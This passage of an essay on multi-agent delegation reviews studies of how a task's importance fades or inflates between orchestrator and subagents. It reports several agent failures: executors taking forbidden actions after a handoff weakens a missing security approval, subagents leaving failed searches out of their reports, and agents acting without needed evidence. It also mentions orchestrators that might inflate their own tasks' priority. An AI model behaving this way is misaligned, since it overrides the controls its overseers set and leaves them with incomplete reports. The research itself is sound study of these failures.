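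Later tests found less benefit. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave five models hard multiple-choice questions in science and engineering. They added threats, offers of tips, or the sentence "This is very important to my career!", and ran every question 25 times in each condition. They found no meaningful overall benefit. The career sentence made a small but statistically significant difference of 4 percentage points for one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the science questions. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) similarly found that fixed emotional prefixes usually change average accuracy only slightly, and that the effects vary by task, model and emotion.

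Meincke and colleagues did see large changes on single questions, with gains of up to 36 percentage points and losses of up to 35. I would not read too much into these. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 runs has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 25) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 points. A swing of 36 points is about two and a half standard errors, and with hundreds of questions and many prompts, chance alone should produce some swings of that size.

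These results probably differ from Zhou and Ackerman's mainly because the type of task is different. An essay can almost always be a bit better, so extra care can improve it. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, and mentioning someone's career won't give a model physics knowledge it lacks. C's task has elements of both. There is one correct account of what it costs to leave the contract, but C is more likely to find it if it reads more.

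The Wharton team mostly used models from 2024, while Zhou and Ackerman used much newer ones, though not the strongest available. Newer models might respond more to exhortation, but these studies can't show whether they do, because the tasks differed as well as the models.

Whether a study finds an improvement also depends on how it measures one. A judge that would give two essays the same 6 out of 7 may still prefer one when it sees them side by side, so Zhou and Ackerman's paired comparisons could detect smaller improvements than the ratings that Nahum and colleagues used. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompting Science Report 1* that even questions with one right answer can be scored in several ways. Suppose adding a sentence to the prompt raises a model's success on a question from 60 correct answers in 100 to 80. Its average accuracy rises by 20 points, but it still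 passes a simple-majority standard and still fails a standard of no errors, so neither standard shows the improvement.

### Telling a model what an error would cost

A subagent that has been told an error would have serious consequences should be more willing to say it isn't sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses the term "strategic responsiveness" for this kind of adjustment, in which a model, without further training, changes whether it answers or abstains as the penalty for errors changes.

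*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found very little of it. The experiment gave leading models of the time standard test questions, explicit permission to abstain and warnings of severe penalties for wrong answers. The models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time, while getting more than 10 percent of the questions wrong. To see how costly this is, suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 100 and an abstention scores zero. A model that always answers and is wrong 10 percent of the time averages

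0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1

points per question, so it would do better to abstain on everything. Training helped where instructions had not, and models trained with different penalties ended up with different balances between answering and avoiding errors. Newer models may do better without special training, but an orchestrator shouldn't assume that stating the cost of an error will make a subagent more cautious.

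*From Evidence to Action* (2026) found a related weakness in agents with tools. It withheld evidence that the agents needed and counted how often they acted anyway, which was about half the time. Adding generic urgency to the prompt changed the count from 23 to 18 of 43 cases for a DeepSeek agent, from 20 to 18 for one built on GLM, and not at all for one built on Qwen. None of these differences was statistically clear. Even an explicit warning about missing support had no consistent effect. These agents were in roughly the position C is in when it finds a reference to a side letter that isn't in the files.

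### Dividing effort between tasks

Studies have tested fairly directly whether telling a model that a task matters changes its effort and the quality of its work, but have only partly tested whether it changes how the model divides effort among tasks. None of the studies here ran a direct test of this, which would give a model several tasks of similar difficulty, mark some at random as important, limit the total effort, and check whether the important ones were done better.

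Nahum and colleagues came closest to testing this. They showed models two tasks and asked them to pick one and do it. When one task came with a promise of $1,000, the models picked it 81.1 percent of the time on average. When one came with the futility prefix, they picked it only 12.5 percent of the time. A sentence unrelated to a task's content can therefore strongly affect which task a model chooses. But a subagent usually can't choose its task. The researchers also stopped the models before they began the work, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would divide its effort if it had to do both tasks.

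Models may also divide their attention differently within one task. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) asked two research agents to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. Some prompts included a sentence asking for special attention to either long-term growth or resilience. Of the 24 reports with a stated priority, 21 focused on it. The research changed less. Only the agent built on an Anthropic model used detectably different search terms, and neither agent found or cited detectably different sources. With six runs per condition, the study could easily have missed a modest change. Still, it suggests that a report can emphasise a priority that the agent didn't investigate any more thoroughly.

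The agents also had to decide for themselves what the priority meant. Among the growth reports that ranked the companies on growth, the OpenAI-based agent's reports considered risk or predictability and favoured Microsoft, while the other agent's looked at the pace of growth and favoured Alphabet. An orchestrator that tells C only that "exit costs are important" similarly leaves C to decide what that means. Passing on the client's one-year condition would give C a test to apply.

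Some requests rank their own parts. *First Things First* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model must satisfy a user's mandatory requirements before the optional ones, for example when choosing a product or a booking, and notes that existing benchmarks rarely measure this. In a simulated rescue, *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (2025) found that the best models put urgent cases first more consistently than a simple fixed procedure. But the fixed procedure rescued more victims, 34 against 28.5 for the best model, because the models also invented plans, repeated actions and stopped too early.

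Turning up a model's effort setting is a poor substitute for telling it where to direct the effort. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the setting barely changed how much models reasoned on arithmetic. It concluded that the setting works more like an upper limit, and that training largely determines how much reasoning each problem gets. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), higher effort improved some aspects of teamwork. But in tasks where nobody was responsible for a problem in the shared workspace, models at high effort wrote 26 percent more and made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. They concentrated on their assigned task and read less of the workspace where the problem was. Among failed runs, they raised the problem in 5 percent at the default setting and in none at high effort. A subagent that reacted to "this is important" in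 the same way might write a very thorough account of clause 14 without opening Schedule 3.

Letting a model choose its own effort level doesn't help if it has no information about the stakes. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* uses a prompt that tells the model that thinking takes time and money, and to choose the lowest level that will still solve the problem. The prompt leaves out the consequences of failure, so the model has no reason to choose a higher level as a safety margin on an important task.

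Another approach is to divide the effort before the subagent starts. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that splits a fixed token budget across questions according to the expected benefit, and gives none to questions where the benefit wouldn't justify the tokens. *ZEBRA* (2026) does something similar for the phases of a coding job. A controller model estimates how many tokens each phase needs and rates its criticality from 0 to 1, but doesn't set the budgets. When money is short, the phases with low ratings lose their budget first. B could use a method like this to give the clause search a larger budget, and this wouldn't depend on how C responds to being told that the search matters. But C would still decide where to look, and if it saw no reason to read past the notice period, it would leave the extra budget unused.

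## How is information about importance lost between agents?

A delegating agent can leave the reason for a task out of its brief, or word it so weakly that the next agent ignores it. Either can happen at a single handoff, and both become more likely as the chain gets longer. The experiments below track related things, such as shared background, technical details, missing approvals and plain facts. None tracks a statement of importance down a real chain of delegation, so their numbers are only a rough guide to how long one would last.

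### What the sender leaves out

An orchestrator has information about the whole job, and to write a good brief it has to account for what the receiving agent lacks. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. Each of its 110 scenarios describes a team of two to six agents and lists 7 to 13 fragments of information in random order. The model decides which fragments each agent needs, once by listing their numbers and once by writing the prompts. One fragment is a distractor that helps the model writing the prompts but none of the agents reading them, such as a tip on formatting prompts. A model passes only if every agent gets all the fragments it needs and nothing else.

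The 33 models passed 17.2 percent of the time on average, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 62.0 percent. These pass rates understate the quality of the briefs, because a single misplaced fragment fails the whole scenario. In a task that only required listing fragments, Claude Opus 4.8 gave agents 95.3 percent of what they needed but passed just 17.7 percent of the time. Many failures came from sending too much. Models sent about two unneeded fragments per scenario in the listing task.

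Models did often leave out one fragment, the background that several agents share. Depending on how the team was organised, they withheld it from between 12.1 and 38.7 percent of the working agents who needed it, and from between 17.3 and 44.9 percent of the reviewers. Sun, Ren and colleagues suggest that shared background is easy to mishandle because it belongs to several roles, not only the one whose task seems most related. Statements of importance have the same problem. "The client signs on Friday" is relevant to every agent working on the contract, so it isn't obviously part of any one agent's instructions.

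The omission rates apply to background, which may or may not include the reason for the task. The paper sets out only one scenario in detail, and even there it gives the missing fragment's heading, "problem context", but not its text.

In the answer key for that scenario, the dispatcher, which decides whose turn comes next, isn't given the problem context because it does no modelling, coding or reviewing itself. This is reasonable when the dispatcher only has to alternate between two pairs of agents. But a dispatcher that had to drop some of the work when time ran short would need to know which parts mattered. An orchestrator that interprets the rule "only what the agent needs to do its job" too narrowly will deliberately remove priority information.

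Models also sometimes identify what an agent needs and then leave it out of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 listed 94.4 percent of the required fragments, but its written prompts contained only 57.6 percent of them. Some of that gap may come from the scoring program, which looks for distinctive phrases and can miss a good paraphrase. When three smaller models listed which fragments each agent needed and why before writing the prompts, their pass rates stayed the same or fell.

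### When the missing detail is the one that matters

PerspectiveGap scores the prompts without running them, so it can't measure the effect of an omission. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) can measure it for one kind of detail. In this test, a model interviews a simulated business user and then builds an AI agent for the business. An orchestrator conducts the interview, and a coding subagent, which sees only what the orchestrator writes to it, writes the code. The researchers audited 292 builds and found 29 (9.9 percent) in which the orchestrator had a necessary detail and never passed it on.

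In all 29 builds, the lost detail was the name of the field in which attached files arrive. One of these builds was for an agent that checks contracts for compliance. The orchestrator, Claude Opus 4.8, told the coder that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The coder guessed three wrong field names, so the finished agent never read the contract it was supposed to review. On the compliance task, builds that lost the field name scored 0.18 on average, and the rest scored 0.44.

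This case helps explain why a sender might omit something vital, even though a field name isn't priority information. The orchestrator's instructions contained only general advice to include relevant context, and a field name looks like a technicality. Nothing indicated that the rest of the work would be useless without this one detail.

The problem's frequency depends on which builds are counted. Three of the seven tasks involve attachments, and the rate among builds for those tasks was 23 percent. Stronger models did better. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field name in 18 builds each, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18. But the audit searched for literal field names, so it would have missed other lost context. A lost reason is harder to detect than a lost field name because there is no fixed string to search for.

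Sometimes the orchestrator never receives the information it needs to pass on. In another 25 builds, the finished agent didn't return its answers in the required form, and in 19 of these the orchestrator had never asked the business user what form was required. Similarly, if the supplier's customer doesn't mention the one-year condition and the orchestrator doesn't ask what the review is for, the later briefs can't include the condition, however well they are written.

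### Details that the sender makes up

An orchestrator can also guess at information it lacks. In *Lost in Delegation*, orchestrators had to find the publication years of books by sending subagents to search the web. One question was about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The subagent correctly answered 2015 for the song, which was the wrong answer to the user's question about the novel.

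The details a model added when delegating were mostly right if it knew the book. When GPT-5 delegated questions about books published after its training data ended, it often added a type of work, such as a novel or a film, and only 4 to 6 percent of these additions were correct. A subagent can also keep relying on a wrong guess despite contrary evidence. GPT-5 sent one to look for a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a novel. The subagent came across the novel three times in its search results but still guessed a release year of 1913.

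These are mistakes about facts, but an orchestrator that doesn't know the stakes could also guess at the stakes. B might call the clause search "a quick routine lookup" just because it looks like one. That could be worse than saying nothing about importance. In the experiments described earlier, telling models that a task was pointless reduced their effort more reliably than encouragement raised it.

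Subagents can also leave failed searches out of their reports. When a web page refused access, agents that did their own searches answered about 73 percent of the affected questions correctly, compared with 52 to 54 percent for agents that delegated. Telling subagents to report such failures brought limited gains.

### When the topic stays but its force goes

Suppose the orchestrator tells B that the client will sign only if it can leave within a year at little cost. B then tells C that the client "is interested in exit terms". Somebody checking the brief for the words "exit terms" would find them, but B has dropped the condition for signing and given C only a topic to mention in its summary. C can report the ninety days' notice and reasonably believe that it has covered exit terms.

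Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of loss in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. They distinguish between information that is still available in a handoff and information that still restricts what the next agent may do. Their experiments use blockers, which are unmet conditions that forbid an action until somebody resolves them. In one example, a company wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. A reviewer notices this, but the approval is then described in the handoff as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

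In every episode, a reviewer with the full record identified the blocker, a model wrote a handoff, and a separate call to a model, the executor, chose an action. The executor saw the handoff, the goal and the possible actions, but not the underlying policy. All 1,296 episodes in the main experiment began with a correct review, so any loss came from the handoff or from how the executor used it. When the handoff stated the blocker directly, the blocker was always preserved and no executor chose a forbidden action.

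The researchers then changed the handoff in five ways. They counted a blocker as weakened if the handoff left out an essential part of it or turned it into a caveat. This table gives the version of each change that weakened the most blockers:

| Change to the handoff | What it does to the blocker | Blockers weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop compression | Summarises it again and again | 97.2% | 31.9% |
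| Ownership deferral | Leaves the unresolved approval for the next agent to deal with | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Convergence | Surrounds it with repeated assurances that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation | Treats it as an adjustment to a plan already under way | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | Cites an earlier case or exception in place of current approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |

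Milder versions of convergence and plan assimilation, which used a single consensus framing or a deadline, weakened about 35 percent of blockers.

Multihop compression damaged the text most, weakening nearly every blocker, but executors chose the forbidden action about half as often after it as after ownership deferral. This may be because a badly compressed handoff gives the executor little reason to go ahead, while under ownership deferral the executor is told that the decision is now its own.

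In the 72 episodes of multihop compression, 53 handoffs had lost the unmet condition itself, so the 97.2 percent does not show that the topic nearly always stayed in the text and lost only its force. The stop status, meaning the statement that the action must wait, was missing from 62. Between 9 and 19 handoffs therefore still named the condition but no longer presented it as a reason to stop. With repeated low-risk framing, 27 of 72 handoffs had lost the condition and 46 had lost the stop status, so at least 19 kept the condition without the stop status. Repeated summarising mostly deletes the condition, while reassurance more often keeps it but removes the stop status.

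### Restoring one part of the message

Sun, Wang and colleagues also tried repairing damaged handoffs. Without a repair, executors chose the forbidden action 81.2 percent of the time. Adding back only the unmet condition reduced this to 73.4 percent, while adding back only the stop label, which states that the action is blocked, reduced it to zero. Telling the executor who could give approval reduced it to 21.9 percent, and telling it what it could safely do instead reduced it to 10.9 percent.

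Reminding the executor that approval was missing hardly changed its behavior, but telling it what followed from the missing approval changed its behavior completely. C's case may be similar, with "Exit terms are relevant" corresponding to the unmet condition and "don't report until you know what it costs to leave in the first year" to the stop label.

However, the setup partly explains the size of the label's effect. The executor was instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative, take a safe alternative when it found an explicit blocker, and treat caveats as non-blocking. It knew in advance what the label meant, which made it more likely to respond to it. In most agent systems, nobody has told the subagent what "high priority" requires it to do.

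A full description can often produce the right behavior without the stop label, but less reliably. In another comparison, the researchers added everything except the label to 64 damaged handoffs, including a statement of which action was forbidden. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 7.0 percent, although executors recognized the blocker as a blocker only 40.6 percent of the time.

A good outcome can also hide a bad handoff. When the executor was told to check for visible authorisation before acting, forbidden actions fell to 1.6 percent, but 95.3 percent of the handoffs were as damaged as before. If one of these executors had passed the work on, the next agent would have received the same weak account without the instruction that made up for it. In the supplier case, C might open Schedule 3 out of habit, which would help the user but wouldn't show that B's brief had conveyed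 why the clause mattered.

These experiments show how a requirement can lose its force, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers chose the five changes because they expected them to weaken blockers, and the tasks were synthetic. In the multihop condition, one model generated the whole simulated chain in a single response, so the 97.2 percent doesn't come from separate agents summarising each other's work. Tests in two common agent frameworks gave similar results, but with only eight episodes for each combination of framework and condition. The share of weakened blockers also varied by model, from 16.2 percent for the largest Qwen model to 70.4 percent for a DeepSeek model across all conditions of the main experiment, including the undamaged ones. In a smaller test of other models, it was only 2.9 percent for GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode off.

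A blocker, such as a missing approval, is also simpler than a degree of importance. The approval either exists or it doesn't, and without it the executor must not take a specific action. A statement that one task matters ten times as much as another doesn't rule out any action, so it should be easier to weaken without anybody noticing, though no one here has measured that.

### A formula for decay

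The simplest model of loss over several hops assumes that each hop keeps the same fraction of the signal. If that fraction is γ and the original strength is S₀, the strength after L hops is

S = γ^L × S₀.

If each agent passes on 80 percent of the signal it receives (γ = 0.8), 64 percent remains after two hops, 51 percent after three, 26 percent after six and 11 percent after ten. Half the signal is lost after ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1 hops, which is about as deep as Claude Code lets subagents nest by default.

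γ has two possible interpretations, which describe different failures. It could be the average strength of the wording, which weakens from "the decision depends on this" to "this is quite important" and then to "note the exit terms". Or it could be the probability that a particular sentence survives a hop. In that case, with γ = 0.8, about half of the agents at the third hop receive the client's condition in full and the rest receive none of it. The average is the same under both interpretations, so reporting only the average hides the agents that were not told their work matters.

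The formula assumes that every hop is equally lossy, regardless of the model, the message format or the distance from the top. It also assumes that each agent learns about importance only from the agent before it, which isn't true when they all read the same project file. It excludes inflation, where importance is strengthened on the way down.

There is some support for a γ near 0.8. *Faithful, Not Corrective* cites Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), where the accuracy of delegated work fell from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages. If each stage kept the same fraction of accuracy, γ would be about 0.76. However, the relay experiments show that the fraction lost often varies widely from hop to hop.

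### Prose and structured messages

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed task briefs along six-hop chains of agents. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as the task's owner, budget and deadline, and what the next person must not do. Every agent saw only the previous message and rewrote the complete handoff in a given format. A strong language model then read each message and answered one question about each fact, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

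The five formats were ordinary prose, prose with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, JSON (text arranged in labelled fields), simple subject-predicate-object lines, and lists of labels and values. When the same strong model also relayed the messages, the format hardly mattered, and every format kept at least 97.3 percent of the facts after six hops. Prose with the precision instruction kept all of them using 143 tokens per message, while JSON kept 99.8 percent using 194.

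The choice of format mattered much more with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. After six hops, prose with the precision instruction kept 81.7 percent of the facts, JSON about 75 percent, and the subject-predicate-object lines 61.2 percent. Converting the original prose into JSON lost a fifth of the facts at the first hop, but only 4.7 percentage points more were lost over the next five. Prose with the precision instruction kept 96.2 percent at the first hop, then lost 14.5 points over the next five.

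The decay formula fails here. JSON messages kept 80 percent of the facts at the first hop. If every later hop had also kept 80 percent, only 26 percent would have remained at the end, but three times as much did. Most of the loss happened when the model first converted the message to JSON, and the format then preserved what was left.

Zeng's explanation is that a fixed set of fields gives each fact a stable place when the next agent rewrites the message. But this protects only information that has a field. The experiment's six fields covered the title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions, but not priority. A deadline would fit under constraints, but the sentence explaining that the whole decision depends on the cost of leaving has no obvious place. A small model might drop it at the first hop, where most of the losses in JSON happened.

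In one condition, each agent had to say which part of the handoff was most time-critical, and explain why, before rewriting it. This step made messages 24 to 53 percent longer but changed the share of facts that survived by less than two percentage points. A program removed each agent's answer before forwarding the message, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judgement about urgency would have survived.

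None of the formats corrected mistakes. When Zeng replaced an owner's name with a false one after the third hop, the false name remained after the sixth hop in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. An incorrect priority would presumably persist just as often.

### What a hundred relays leave

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran much longer chains. They passed a 195-word news story about the renovation of three public libraries through 100 relays of Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated the process 100 times. Each relay received the previous message with a request to share its important parts with the next AI agent. The story contained 26 details that the researchers had marked in advance, including names, dates, amounts, quotations and qualifications.

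On average, 8.8 details survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Nearly all the loss happened in the first 20 relays, after which the messages changed little. A constant γ can't produce this pattern. If γ is 0.989, the formula gives the right total after 100 relays but predicts 21 details after 20, when about 9 were left. If γ is 0.947, it fits the first 20 relays but predicts that almost nothing will be left after 100. A better description would separate details that survive indefinitely from those that quickly disappear.

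The survival of priority information therefore depends more on what kind of detail it is than on the number of relays. The city's name survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities lasted well. Percentages, quotations, durations, claims and qualifications were lost quickly, with half of the claims and qualifications gone after one relay. The client's condition combines a duration ("within a year") with a qualification ("only if"), so it seems likely to be lost quickly too. But this ranking is only suggestive, because it comes from a single article with one place name, one duration and two qualifications. The instruction also asked for the important parts, and a model might well treat a client's condition for signing as one of them.

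Strong and weak wording both became more moderate as texts were relayed. The researchers wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts but different degrees of confidence. On a scale from 0 to 10, the versions initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 relays, they were all close to 4.4, with a spread of 0.6.

If statements of importance behave in the same way, "critical" and "minor" would both arrive as something like "fairly important", and the agent would lose the distinction that helps it divide its effort. But importance is different from confidence, and a model might preserve a claim about the world, such as "This decides whether the client signs", better than it preserves an emphatic tone.

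Relaying also weakened comparisons between considerations. Another text presented three views on how organisations should handle personal data, along with a statement that every approach involved trade-offs. After 100 relays, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, and 41 percent of the texts no longer mentioned any trade-off. Instructional phrases such as "ensure" and "prioritize" became almost three times as frequent. The same process could turn a brief that explained what the client would give up for an easy exit into a list of things to check.

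These changes were hard to notice from the final texts. People rated the relayed versions as more credible and polished than the originals, despite learning fewer facts from them.

### Whether the agents were told to be accurate

Zeng's strong relay lost almost nothing in six hops, while Gemini lost most of the news story within 20 hops. The experiments used different models, texts and chain lengths, and they also gave the agents different instructions. Zeng told every agent to reissue the complete handoff, while Ghafouri and Ferrara told theirs to share the important parts. An agent told to share the important parts may have been following instructions when it left out two thirds of a story.

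*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, sets standards for experiments on groups of language models. One standard is that instructions shouldn't steer the agents towards a particular outcome. If they do, the results of a relay experiment may reflect the prompt's instructions. For example, agents will keep messages intact if they are told to be accurate and shorten them if they are asked for a summary.

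Zeng's data allow a partial check, because two of the formats were prose and differed only in the precision instruction. With the small model, the instruction raised the share of facts that survived six hops word for word from 70.7 to 81.5 percent. With the strong model, ordinary prose lost so little that there was almost nothing to gain. This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because even the agents writing ordinary prose had been told to reissue everything.

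Neither instruction matches real delegation well. B has to write C a new message for a narrower task and decide which parts of the orchestrator's brief still apply. This differs both from writing a general summary and from copying the whole brief, which includes price table details that C doesn't need. Zeng thinks that large losses come from pipelines in which agents transform the content, or from weak models. Delegation always involves some transformation, so the near-perfect results for strong models probably show what is possible when agents try to preserve something, rather than what happens by default.

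The orchestrator could therefore easily ask B to copy the client's condition word for word into any brief it writes, and leave B free to rewrite everything else. Srivastava and colleagues plan a similar fix for their lost field names. They plan to give the coding subagent the specification as a file so that no orchestrator has to describe it. Neither measure helps if the condition is missing from the first brief.

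### Priorities inside companies

Human organisations also lose information about priorities from one level to the next. In *No One Knows Your Strategy — Not Even Your Top Leaders*, Donald Sull, Charles Sull and James Yoder (2018) report surveys of managers at 124 organisations. Only 28 percent of the executives and middle managers responsible for carrying out strategy could list three of their company's strategic priorities. About half of top executives could, compared with about a fifth of the people who reported to them and roughly one in eight frontline supervisors.

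The steepest fall is between the top executives and their direct reports, which looks more like the early losses in the relay experiments than like steady decay. But the surveys compared answers to the same question at different levels and didn't track a message down the hierarchy, so they can't show where each priority was lost. Since about half of the top executives couldn't list three priorities either, they probably never passed on some of the priorities that people lower down couldn't list.

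Naming a priority also shows only that its topic was passed on. A supervisor might correctly list "customer retention" as a priority and still not know whether to refund an angry customer at a loss.

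## How does importance get exaggerated on the way down?

A task can also sound more important at the bottom of a chain than it is. Agents then waste effort on small tasks and have more trouble picking out the few important ones. Some senders exaggerate on purpose, but the last agent can overestimate a task's importance even when every agent in the chain tells the truth about its own work.

### Local importance reported as global

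Suppose the orchestrator judges that the contract review accounts for 0.6 of the decision whether to sign and formatting the final report for 0.05. Other work, such as checking the supplier's finances, accounts for the rest. The orchestrator gives the review to B and the formatting to another agent, D. B judges that the clause search accounts for 0.9 of the review and hands it to C. D judges that choosing the right template accounts for 0.9 of the formatting and hands it to E. B tells C that its task is critical, and D tells E the same.

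Both statements are fair descriptions of local importance. For global importance, each local weight has to be multiplied by the weight of the task above it:

clause search: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

template: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045

The clause search matters twelve times as much to the user's decision, but C and E have received the same word.

The multiplication comes from the analytic hierarchy process, Thomas Saaty's method for breaking a decision into levels and weighing the parts. Saaty's *How to Make a Decision Scientifically* describes the steps. The decision maker compares the items on one level two at a time, turns the comparisons into weights, and multiplies each weight by that of the item above. If an item serves several items above it, the decision maker adds the products to get its "global priority". If the clause search also made up a tenth of a comparison with rival suppliers, and that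 comparison carried 0.2 of the decision, the search would gain 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, bringing its global priority to 0.56.

*The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, 1999) discusses the scale normally used for these comparisons, which runs from 1 (equally important) to 9 (far more important). B gets its 0.9 by rating the clause search at 9 against the rest of the review, since 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, and D gets the same figure in the same way. Both used the top of the scale honestly, because each compared a task only with its neighbours.

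D could correct this if the orchestrator had told it that formatting carries 0.05 of the decision. It would multiply the weights, get 0.045, and pass that on. Words can't be multiplied, and there is no agreed term for a "critical" part of a "minor" task, so the easiest thing for D is to drop "minor". An agent that uses words can also call all its subtasks critical, whereas weights under each parent have to add up to one, so an agent can't raise one subtask without lowering another.

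The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose each agent splits its work into three subtasks with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and labels the heaviest one critical. Three rounds of splitting produce 27 tasks at the bottom, and 9 of them are labelled critical. The most important of the 9 has a global weight of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The least important has a global weight of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.006, or 1/36 as much. Some unlabelled tasks also outrank labelled ones. A task with weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 has a global weight of 0.108, which is 18 times that of the least important critical task.

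### Where multiplying weights fails

Saaty's method adds up contributions, and he counts this additive synthesis among its seven pillars. But in many jobs, one failed part can make the others worthless. Suppose the client's purchasing system accepts reports in only one template. If E picks the wrong template, the report doesn't reach the user by Friday, and C's excellent clause search is worth nothing. The template's importance is 1 because the whole goal fails without it, so it was correct to tell E that the template was "critical". In the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, the field name that some orchestrators failed to pass on was essential in the same way.

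A more general definition of a part's importance covers both cases:

importance of a part = value if everything works − value if everything except that part works.

If the values of the parts add up, these differences sum to the value of the whole. If every part is indispensable, each difference equals the value of the whole, so a job with five indispensable parts has five parts of importance 1. Telling all five agents that their work is critical is accurate in that case, but it doesn't help anyone decide which part to do first.

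Backup has the reverse effect. If three agents search for the same clause independently and any one of them would find it, one agent's failure doesn't affect the result. Each agent's importance is then close to zero, although the search as a whole still accounts for 0.54 of the decision. Weights can also go out of date. If the financial check shows that the supplier is about to go bankrupt, the user won't sign anyway, so the clause search no longer matters.

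*The Analytic Hierarchy and Analytic Network Processes* describes Saaty's generalisation of his method, which handles some of this by allowing elements to depend on each other or feed back into each other. For a brief, a plain sentence is probably more practical. E can learn why the template matters from "the system will reject the report if the template is wrong", but not from 0.045 or "critical".

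### Competing for scarce steel

Senders have a reason to exaggerate when they compete for something scarce. The United States had this problem on a large scale during the Second World War. War production grew from 2 percent of national output in 1939 to 10 percent in 1941 and 40 percent in 1943, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, and the factories needed more steel, copper and aluminum than the country could supply.

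From 1940 the American government tried to manage this with priority ratings. A supplier had to fill higher-rated orders first. A manufacturer with a rated order could extend the rating to its own suppliers, so the rating passed down the chain with the work. The grades at first ran from A-1 to A-10. So much military work qualified for A-1 that officials divided it into ten steps, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and orders then crowded into A-1-a. In June 1942 the government added a new series above the old one, from AA-1 to AA-4, with AAA for emergencies.

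Even that series needed more steps. *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the official history of the Manhattan District, which built the atomic bomb, lists a rating called AA-2X. The name suggests that officials added it between existing grades. The volume puts AAA, AA-1 and AA-2X under "special authorizations", so even this project needed special permission to use them.

Adding a new top grade doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two contractors each want 80 tons of steel and the mill has 100. If both have the same rating, they get 50 tons each. If only one has a top rating, it gets 80 tons and the other gets 20. Each contractor therefore does better with a top rating whatever the other one has, but once both have it, the mill can't use the rating to choose between them. If a higher grade is added, both contractors have the same incentive to seek it.

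This can happen even when contractors rate their orders honestly, because many orders in a war really are vital. If the mill has 100 tons and receives vital orders for 150, accurate ratings will put all of them at the top, since there is no limit on how many orders can have the top rating. The mill still won't know which 50 tons to refuse.

The government responded by allocating quantities of materials. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminum, and the Board could add other materials. The plan took partial effect on April 1, 1943, and full effect on July 1, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). Each quarter, fourteen "claimant agencies" received allotments. They included the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission, the office that ran Lend-Lease aid to allies, and the Office of Civilian Supply. The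 agencies divided their allotments among their contractors, who passed shares on to subcontractors.

Under this system, an agency that gave more steel to one programme had less for its others, so calling everything urgent no longer got it more metal. An agency could still overstate how much it needed, which may be partly why the Board issued detailed instructions on bills of materials, the lists of what goes into each product. It is easier to check whether a truck needs two tons of steel than whether it deserves an AA-1 rating.

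The plan also dealt with timing. According to the Naval Institute, its purpose was to deliver materials at the right time "and not before the right time", since metal sitting in one factory's yard is no use to another. The allotments worked alongside the ratings. *General Priorities Program* lists priority ratings, urgency standings, production schedules and Controlled Materials Plan allotments as separate instruments, all of which the atomic bomb project used. The project needed an allotment to claim any steel, and the other instruments helped determine when the steel arrived.

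It is hard to judge how much the plan contributed to the war effort's success. The plan came into full operation in mid-1943, after much of the shift to war production had taken place under the older system, so it can't explain the earlier growth.

Agents could have the same problem if several orchestrators share a queue. On a task board like the one in Hermes Agent, a dispatcher starts the highest-priority cards first, so any orchestrator could help its own branch by giving all its cards the top number. Contractors had profits and delivery dates to protect, and it's not clear that an AI agent would have a comparable motive unless its instructions or training rewarded it for finishing its own branch early. But agents would also fill the top grade if each honestly reported local importance, as D did.

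A fixed number of tokens or tool calls would be the equivalent of a steel allotment. If B has 100,000 tokens for the review and gives 60,000 to the clause search, it has 40,000 left for everything else, so exaggerating the importance of the search would leave B with fewer tokens for the rest of the review.

### CRITICAL and MUST

Prompt writers have long used capital letters and words such as CRITICAL and MUST to make models follow instructions. Model developers now recommend doing this less, mainly because newer models can overreact to it.

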